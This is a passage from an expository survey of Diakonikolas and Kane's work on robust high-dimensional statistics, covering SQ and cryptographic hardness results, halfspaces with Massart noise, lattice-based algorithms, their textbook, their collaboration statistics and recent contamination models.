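If A consists of k thin Gaussians at suitable points on the line, it can match 2k − 1 moments. In d dimensions, the data then look like k parallel pancakes, thin along v and wide in every other direction. About k·log d samples are enough in principle for this family, but Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that every SQ algorithm needs time d^Ω(k), meaning d to a power at least proportional to k. This explains why, after decades of work on mixtures, the known algorithms all had k in the exponent of their running time unless the groups were far apart.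 The pancakes hardly overlap, so the groups are easy to separate once v is known, and the difficulty is in finding v. The argument does not cover mixtures of round Gaussians, because it needs groups that are thin in one direction.

For the bound to apply to the filter, A has to be a Gaussian that an adversary has altered. If the Gaussian's mean is shifted by 100ε, for example, an adversary who controls a fraction ε of the points can delete some and add others so that about log^(1/4)(1/ε) moments still match those of an unshifted Gaussian. An SQ algorithm with error proportional to ε therefore needs time d^Ω(log^(1/4)(1/ε)), which is more than polynomial. The three researchers also constructed an algorithm that achieves this error in roughly d^O(√log(1/ε)) time. So the filter's error has the best order possible for a polynomial-time SQ algorithm.

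The result depends on the adversary's ability to delete points. At about the same time, the six researchers behind the filter found a fast algorithm with error proportional to ε for an adversary who can only add points.

Corruption can also increase the amount of data a fast algorithm needs. Estimating a mean with only k nonzero coordinates out of d takes about k·log d samples in principle, with or without corruption, but a fast SQ algorithm needs nearly k² when the data is corrupted. The same construction gave a testing result that holds for every algorithm, however slow. Checking whether a Gaussian's mean is zero takes about √d samples with clean data, but about d when a small constant fraction may be corrupted.

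### Halfspaces with Massart noise

The next major application was to classification. A halfspace labels each point according to which side of a flat boundary it lies on. Under Massart noise, each label is flipped at random with its own unknown probability of at most η, where η is less than one half. Human labelling errors are like this, since people make more mistakes on some examples than on others.

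Fast algorithms had existed since the 1990s for the case where every label has the same probability of being wrong. If an adversary chooses which labels to falsify, even doing slightly better than guessing is intractable. Massart noise lies between these two cases. In 1988 Robert Sloan asked whether a fast algorithm could learn a special class of halfspaces under Massart noise. By 2019 there was still no known fast algorithm that could guarantee an error of at most 49%, even with only 1% noise, unless the points followed a convenient distribution.

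Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm whose error is as close to η as desired. It scores each candidate boundary by adding a penalty for misclassified points and subtracting a smaller credit for correct ones, both in proportion to their distance from the boundary. With the right ratio of penalty to credit, the average score at a point equals its distance times (error rate − λ), where λ is slightly above η. The true boundary has an error rate of at most η everywhere, so its total score is negative, and the lowest-scoring boundary's must be too. This is possible only if the error rate is below λ beyond some distance from that boundary. The algorithm labels the points in that region, sets them aside and repeats the procedure on the rest.

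The guarantee can still be far from the best possible. Suppose η is 30%, but only one point in 1,000 has any noise. The true halfspace then has an error of at most 0.03%, while the algorithm guarantees only about 30%. The 2019 paper suggested that improving on this guarantee might be computationally hard.

In *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2020) proved that no efficient statistical query (SQ) algorithm can guarantee an error below a fixed fraction of η, even if the best halfspace's error shrinks almost as fast as a power of 1/d. If that error is far below 1/d, the problem becomes easy, because a sample of moderate size probably contains no wrong labels and linear programming finds a halfspace that fits it.

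In the proof, the points labelled + and the points labelled − both match many moments of a Gaussian along a hidden direction. A single cut cannot separate the two groups, because their moments nearly determine how much of each group lies on either side. Diakonikolas and Kane therefore used many cuts. A "comb" of equally spaced points with Gaussian weights matches the moments of a Gaussian very closely, even though nearly all its weight is on a few points. They gave the two labels combs with different offsets and widened each point into an interval. The intervals grow with distance from the centre until they overlap, and there the + label is always likely enough to satisfy the noise bound.

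The rule that separates the teeth is a polynomial with many sign changes. It is not a halfspace in the original coordinates, but it becomes one if every product of coordinates up to the polynomial's degree is made a new coordinate, because the polynomial is linear in those products. Only about a fraction η of the labels are −, so always answering + gives an error of about η. Doing much better would require finding the hidden direction. Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, raised the lower bound on the error from a fraction of η to η, matching what the known algorithms achieve.

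These bounds left open whether an algorithm outside the SQ model could do better. In *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve an error below a fixed fraction of η if a problem called Learning with Errors takes nearly exponential time to solve. In that problem, an algorithm receives random vectors x, each paired with a number y. It must determine whether the y values are also random or whether each is the inner product of x with a secret vector, plus a small error, modulo a fixed number. Cryptographers base encryption schemes on the difficulty of this task.

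The proof converts these data into labelled points, keeping only the samples with suitable values of y. If there is a secret, the points form combs along the secret direction. Otherwise, the labels are almost unrelated to the points. A good halfspace learner would succeed only in the first case, so it would solve the cryptographic problem. The small errors in y blur the teeth of the combs, making both labels equally likely in some places, which the Massart noise model does not allow. Diakonikolas and colleagues removed these places by cutting gaps in one of the combs.

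### The lattice counterexample

For most of the other problems in this section, the evidence of hardness covered only SQ algorithms and similar restricted classes, so a fast algorithm outside those classes might still exist. In *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2021), Diakonikolas and Kane found such an algorithm for a special case of their own hard problem.

In the two-Gaussian example, the variance 1 − a² falls to zero as a grows to 1, and the pancakes become thinner. At a = 1, every point lies on one of two parallel planes, the divergence χ² is infinite, and the 2017 bound gives no information.

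The new algorithm works whenever the values along v are whole numbers of moderate size, here 1 and −1:

1. Take d + 1 points x₁, x₂ and so on. In d dimensions they must satisfy a linear relation, c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … = 0, and the algorithm can compute the coefficients.
2. Let nᵢ be the unknown whole number that gives the position of xᵢ along v. These numbers satisfy the same relation, c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … = 0.
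3. Because the coefficients are effectively random real numbers, only one set of small whole numbers fits, apart from its multiples. Find it with the LLL algorithm, a method from 1982 for finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points).
4. Solve the linear equations v·xᵢ = nᵢ for v.

In 1,000 dimensions this takes 1,001 samples, while the best earlier fast method needed about a million. Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, independently found a very similar algorithm. They also proved that no method can recover the direction exactly from d − 1 samples. The algorithm was a surprise because other researchers had proved that two further classes of algorithms, low-degree polynomials and the sum-of-squares hierarchy of convex programs, need far more data for this problem. Many theorists had taken those proofs as strong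 evidence that any fast algorithm would need more data than is necessary in principle.

Both lattice algorithms need almost perfect data. With 2d samples, the version by Diakonikolas and Kane tolerates errors that are exponentially small in d, which for d = 1,000 means positions correct to hundreds of decimal places. The method fails if the noise is only as small as some power of 1/d. Zadik and colleagues point out that a noisy version of the problem is hard for every polynomial-time algorithm under a standard assumption in lattice-based cryptography. The counterexample therefore does not affect mixtures whose pancakes have ordinary thickness, such as the one with a = 0.9, but it shows that a lower bound for a restricted class of algorithms is weak evidence of hardness when the data have an exact algebraic structure.

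### Fewer conditions and stronger tests

In *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (2024), Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues removed the condition that χ² be finite, proving that matching moments is enough to make the problem hard for SQ algorithms. The old proof compared pairs of hidden directions, which fails when χ² is infinite. The new one shows directly that for any single query, nearly every hidden direction gives almost the same answer as a Gaussian. The required tolerance is about d^(−m/4), and for some choices of A, a single query that is only slightly more precise solves the problem.

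This theorem covers the two-plane example and others like it, and proves that lattice reduction outperforms every efficient SQ algorithm on such data, so the objection from lattices remains. In practice, the theorem helps with problems where χ² is finite but huge, such as list-decodable estimation. There, the earlier bound gave no information when the uncorrupted fraction α was very small compared with 1/log d. The new bound shows that for any α, reducing the error to about α^(−1/m) requires a tolerance of d^(−Ω(m)) or exponentially many queries, which agrees with the trade-off in the 2017 list-decoding algorithm.

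Another line of work rules out a larger class of algorithms. A low-degree polynomial test computes a polynomial from the whole data set, for instance the number of triangles in a network, and compares it with a cut-off. The standard lower bounds for these tests show only that the polynomial's average does not change much relative to its random variation. A cut-off can still work, because a few extreme values may hide a clear difference in the typical ones. In *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025) quote Wein's earlier remark that ruling out every cut-off "seems beyond our current capabilities".

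They proved the first substantial bound of this kind. If A matches m moments, a polynomial test with fewer than about d^(m/4) samples cannot reliably tell hidden-direction data from Gaussian data, whatever its cut-off, unless its degree is at least a power of d. Computing a general polynomial of that degree takes exponential time. For a mixture of k Gaussians, the bound is nearly d^(k/2) samples. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the bound for ten Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions is about 10¹⁵ samples, while about 10,000 are enough in principle.

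The proof shows that hidden-direction data "fool" these tests, and so returns to the subject of the 2010 paper on threshold functions. It replaces the Gaussian samples with hidden-direction samples one at a time and shows that each replacement barely changes the test's average output. To do this, it smooths the jump at the cut-off, as in 2010, and expands the smooth function in powers of the position along v. The first m terms agree for the two kinds of sample because the moments match. The later terms are small because v is random and a polynomial usually changes slowly along a random direction.

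The exponent m/4 is half of what the earlier bounds for SQ algorithms and low-degree polynomials give when χ² is finite. No larger exponent holds for general A, because Diakonikolas and colleagues also found a distribution for which a polynomial test succeeds with about d^(m/4) samples. The theorem requires only that A have matching moments, so it too covers cases where lattice reduction needs only about d samples. In November 2025 the researchers listed as open whether a finite χ² would allow a stronger bound, and whether similar bounds hold for other problems, including the hidden group in a network.

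## The book, the co-authors and the work since 2020

The 2016 algorithms soon led to robust methods for many other tasks. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) surveyed the main ideas in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, concentrating on estimating means. The survey is a longer version of their chapter in Roughgarden's multi-author collection, *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms*. The central part of the survey reappears, under nearly the same headings, as the second chapter of their textbook.

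### The textbook

Cambridge University Press published *Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2023) in September 2023. The book is 300 pages long and is for graduate students, researchers and professionals in machine learning theory. The first of its eight chapters is an introduction, and the rest cover, in order, mean estimation, faster and more efficient algorithms, covariance, list-decodable estimation, higher moments, training models on corrupted data, and information-computation gaps. The book covers two of the three lines of joint work but has no chapter on the third, distribution testing. Each chapter proves the basic results and leaves side results to the exercises. Diakonikolas and Kane's *Graduate Text in Algorithmic Aspects of Robust Statistics* is a free version on the web.

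In an endorsement for the publisher, the computer scientist Ravi Kannan praised the book's combination of intuitive descriptions and rigorous proofs. J. J. Meier, reviewing it for *Choice*, recommended it for a one-semester graduate course but noted that it requires a strong background in computer science and statistics. Researchers still use the book's central notion, stability, which appears, for example, in the subtitle of *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026), a paper that cites the book.

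### Stability

Stability is a property of the clean data, before the adversary touches them. Removing any small fraction of the points must barely change their mean or their variance in any direction. For the exact definition, let S be a finite set of points from a distribution with mean μ, and let 0 < ε < 1/2 and δ ≥ ε. S is (ε, δ)-stable if the following two conditions hold for every direction v (a vector of length 1) and every subset S′ that contains at least a fraction 1 − ε of the points:

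- The average of v·(x − μ) over S′ is at most δ in absolute value.
- The average of (v·(x − μ))² over S′ differs from 1 by at most δ²/ε.

The definition is for data whose variance is at most 1 in every direction, which rescaling can ensure.

The main lemma applies when an adversary replaces a fraction ε of a stable set and the altered set has variance at most 1 + λ in every direction. The altered set's mean is then within a constant multiple of δ + √(ελ) of μ. The δ term accounts for the good points that the adversary deleted, and the √(ελ) term comes from the rule behind the filter.

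The lemma follows from the same rule. Stability implies that the surviving good points have a variance of at least about 1 − δ²/ε in every direction, so the false points can add at most about λ + δ²/ε to the variance. The rule then implies that they shift the mean by at most about √(ελ) + δ, and the mean of the surviving good points is within δ of μ.

An algorithm therefore only has to remove points, or reduce their weights, until no direction has a variance much above 1 + δ²/ε. Its error is then of order δ. Diakonikolas and Kane derived both the filter and the convex program from this principle. The convex program needs only stability, while some versions of the filter need further conditions. The argument uses probability only to show that a random sample is stable and to find its δ.

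With enough samples, δ matches the errors given earlier for the filter, which are of order ε√log(1/ε) for Gaussian data and of order √ε for data known only to have bounded variance. At 1% corruption, these are about 0.02 and 0.1.

The difference comes from the tails. A variance of 1 allows 1% of the original points to lie 10 units from the rest, because 0.01 × 10² = 1. If the adversary deletes them, the mean moves by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and no algorithm can detect the deletion. A Gaussian has almost no points that far out. Distributions with variance 1 in every direction and a bounded fourth moment fall in between, with an error of order ε^(3/4), or about 0.03.

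### The partnership in numbers

The June 2026 version of Kane's publication list has 104 entries written with Diakonikolas, including surveys and unfinished papers but not the book. Of these, 76 date from 2020 or later. Only 11 have no other author.

Alistair Stewart co-authored 20 entries, all from 2016 to 2021, including the papers that began the work on corrupted data and on SQ lower bounds. He worked on 15 of the 17 joint entries from 2016 to 2018. Since 2021 the most frequent co-author has been Thanasis Pittas of Wisconsin, with 21 entries. Stewart and Pittas share one paper, on lower bounds for list-decodable regression. Nikos Zarifis has 15 entries, Sihan Liu of UC San Diego has 13, and Ankit Pensia has 12. The order of authors on Kane's papers is alphabetical or random, so it does not show who did what.

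Kane also sorts the papers by topic, and each joint entry appears under exactly one heading. The table gives the main ones.

| Topic | Joint entries | All of Kane's entries |
|---|---|---|
| Robust statistics | 35 | 37 |
| Distribution testing | 17 | 18 |
| Noise between random and adversarial | 12 | 13 |
| Information-computation gaps | 11 | 14 |
| Halfspaces | 8 | 8 |
| Method of moments | 6 | 6 |
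| Other learning theory | 6 | 12 |
| Active learning | 3 | 10 |
| Polynomial threshold functions | 3 | 17 |

The figure for information-computation gaps understates the work on hardness, because Kane files many of the SQ lower bounds under robust statistics or noise.

Nearly everything Kane has written on robust statistics and testing is joint work with Diakonikolas. Kane wrote most of his papers on polynomial threshold functions and active learning (where the algorithm chooses which questions to ask) without Diakonikolas, as well as his papers on number theory, streaming algorithms (which process data too large to store), and which distributions very simple circuits can generate. Diakonikolas's work without Kane includes the early papers on structured distributions and the 2019 algorithm for halfspaces with Massart noise.

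### What the two say the work is for

In the 2019 survey, Diakonikolas and Kane argue that any estimator for practical use has to be robust, because real data never fit a Gaussian exactly. Their examples are biological data, which often contain natural outliers, and data poisoning, in which a few fake examples can badly damage a machine learning model. The abstract of a talk evidently by Diakonikolas, Wharton's *Algorithmic Questions in High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, mentions uses in exploratory data analysis and adversarial machine learning.

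According to the textbook's author notes, Diakonikolas works on the algorithmic foundations of machine learning, while Kane's interests are number theory, combinatorics, computational complexity and computational statistics.

### False points with honest noise

An all-powerful adversary is a sensible model of data poisoning but a pessimistic one for ordinary errors. It also limits how much more data can help. Even in Huber's weaker model, an adversary can add outliers to two Gaussians whose means are about ε apart and make the resulting distributions identical, so no amount of data can reduce the error below order ε. Several recent papers restrict the adversary enough to remove this limit. Below, ε is still the corruption rate, and δ is the error the user wants to reach.

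In mean-shift contamination, each genuine point comes from a Gaussian around the true mean μ, and each false point comes from a Gaussian of the same shape around any centre the adversary chooses. A faulty instrument would produce such data if it added an arbitrary amount to some readings but kept its usual random error.

All the points then have the same known blur. With unlimited data, one could determine their distribution exactly, remove the blur and recover the distribution of the centres, which has more than half its weight at μ. Other researchers had already shown that this works in one dimension with 2^(1/δ²) samples, up to a constant in the exponent. But in d dimensions, every known method with this accuracy took time exponential in d.

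Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination*, gave the first fast algorithm:

1. Find a rough estimate of the mean by a standard robust method, and subtract it from every point.
2. Compute the second moments in all directions, giving distant points less weight, and subtract what the blur alone would contribute.
3. Keep only the directions in which the result is large.
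4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until about 1/δ² dimensions remain, then search those exhaustively.

The directions discarded in step 3 contain almost none of the remaining error in the mean. False centres can only add to a second moment, so they can't cancel the contribution of the honest points. They could still inflate the second moment in many directions at once, but the lower weight for distant points prevents this. The final search takes time exponential in 1/δ², but the problem requires a number of samples exponential in 1/δ² anyway. The whole algorithm needs about d/δ² + 2^(O(1/δ²)) samples, which is close to the minimum, and it tolerates up to 49% false points.

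A year later, in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination*, Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026) determined roughly how much data the problem needs when the blur has some other known shape. Their method again uses the Fourier transform, which turns blurring into multiplication. Dividing the transform of the data by that of the blur gives the transform of the centres. Because most centres are at μ, the result is close to a pure wave determined by μ.

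The algorithm rules out a wrong candidate at distance δ from μ by finding a frequency at which the candidate's wave differs from the true one by more than the corruption could cause. This frequency must be at least about ε/δ, and the transform of the blur must not be tiny there, because dividing by a tiny number magnifies the sampling error.

A Gaussian's transform shrinks extremely fast, so the number of samples grows like exp((ε/δ)²). Shapes with corners or edges need far fewer samples. With 10% corruption (ε = 0.1) and a target error of δ = 0.01 in one dimension, the upper bounds are about 10⁴³ samples for a Gaussian, a million for a Laplace distribution (which has a sharp peak) and 100 for a uniform distribution on an interval. These figures omit constants, including one in the Gaussian's exponent, so only the contrast between them is meaningful. For some smooth shapes, the transform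 is exactly zero above a certain frequency, and the error then has a lower limit.

This result concerns how much data the algorithm needs, not how long it runs. When d is large, the algorithm tries exponentially many candidates. Another group working at the same time found a fast algorithm for many shapes, but for Gaussian data it needs a number of samples exponential in d. In a further paper, at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), Diakonikolas, Kane and four co-authors treated Gaussians with unknown covariance. Their algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, slightly more than polynomial.

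### Data that go missing

Missing data can also distort an estimate. People with depression, for example, are more likely to return incomplete questionnaires, so the complete ones are not a fair sample. In *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026), Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas studied a model of this problem that other researchers had proposed in 2024. An adversary sets, for each possible value, the probability that a point with that value goes missing, but can't add or move points. This probability can't exceed ε, a limit the three compare to the one on label errors under Massart noise.

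Hiding points can reduce the density at any value to no less than 1 − ε times the original. But the densities of two Gaussians whose means are δ apart differ by a factor of about e^(δx) at a distance x from the centre. At distances beyond B = ln(1/(1 − ε))/δ, this factor is larger than hiding could produce, so the visible points there rule out the wrong mean. The error can therefore be made as small as desired, even if ε is above one half.

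The drawback is that points so far out are rare. If up to 10% of the points can be missing, detecting a shift of 0.05 requires points more than 2.1 units from the mean on one side, and one in 57 points from a Gaussian is that far out. Detecting a shift of 0.02 requires points more than 5.3 units out, and only one in 15 million is.

In high dimensions there is also an information-computation gap. In principle, it is enough to have a number of samples proportional to d, plus a term of about exp(B²), but an SQ algorithm needs roughly d^(B²) samples or exponentially many queries. Both exponents omit constants and logarithmic factors. The proof uses the hidden-direction method. The adversary can hide points so that the data match about B² moments of a Gaussian with a different mean.

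The three also found an algorithm whose sample requirement roughly matches this bound. It computes moments up to order about B², finds the few directions in which they are unusual, and searches only those. Its running time is polynomial in d and the number of samples, apart from a factor that doesn't depend on d but grows doubly exponentially with B². The method is therefore practical only when δ is not much smaller than ε.

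Mean-shift contamination has no such gap for Gaussians with known covariance, even though the adversary can place false centres anywhere. Those centres cannot cancel the second moments of the uncorrupted points, whereas selectively hiding data can disguise a shift in many moments at once.

### Multi-index models

Diakonikolas and Kane have also used moments to learn functions that have many inputs but a simple hidden structure. A multi-index model is a function of d inputs that depends only on their projection onto a K-dimensional space, where K is much smaller than d. For example, a rule that takes 1,000 measurements but uses only three weighted sums of them has K = 3. A halfspace has K = 1. A multiclass linear classifier computes one weighted sum for each of K classes and picks the class with the largest sum.

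At FOCS 2025, Diakonikolas, Iakovidis, Kane and Zarifis presented an algorithm that learns such classifiers from Gaussian points even if an adversary has falsified some of the labels. Its error is at most a constant times that of the best classifier, plus δ. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2026), in *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners*, give its running time as a fixed power of d times 2^poly(K/δ). The older method, fitting a polynomial to the labels, has poly(K/δ) in the exponent of d, which makes it much slower when d is large.

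Their own paper, dated November 2026, replaces the Gaussian with any log-concave distribution, a class that includes the Gaussian, the Laplace distribution and the uniform distribution on any convex shape. For multiclass classifiers, the new algorithm is faster than the 2025 one, but its error may be larger by a factor of about K.

For a single halfspace, the best earlier polynomial-time algorithm for log-concave data guaranteed an error of roughly the square root of the best halfspace's error, and the new guarantee is nearly proportional to that error. If the best halfspace misclassifies 1% of the points, the guaranteed error falls from about 10% to about 1%, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The paper also gives the first algorithm faster than polynomial fitting for points that must satisfy two halfspaces at once. No such algorithm had existed for general log-concave data, even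 with correct labels.

The method is a form of boosting, which combines many weak classifiers, each only slightly better than guessing. Boosting trains each new classifier on a selection of the data that may no longer be log-concave. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore look for directions in which the moments of the selected points differ from those of the full data, and use these directions to cut the space into convex regions. In most of these regions the moments nearly agree, and there a low-degree polynomial is enough to give a weak classifier.
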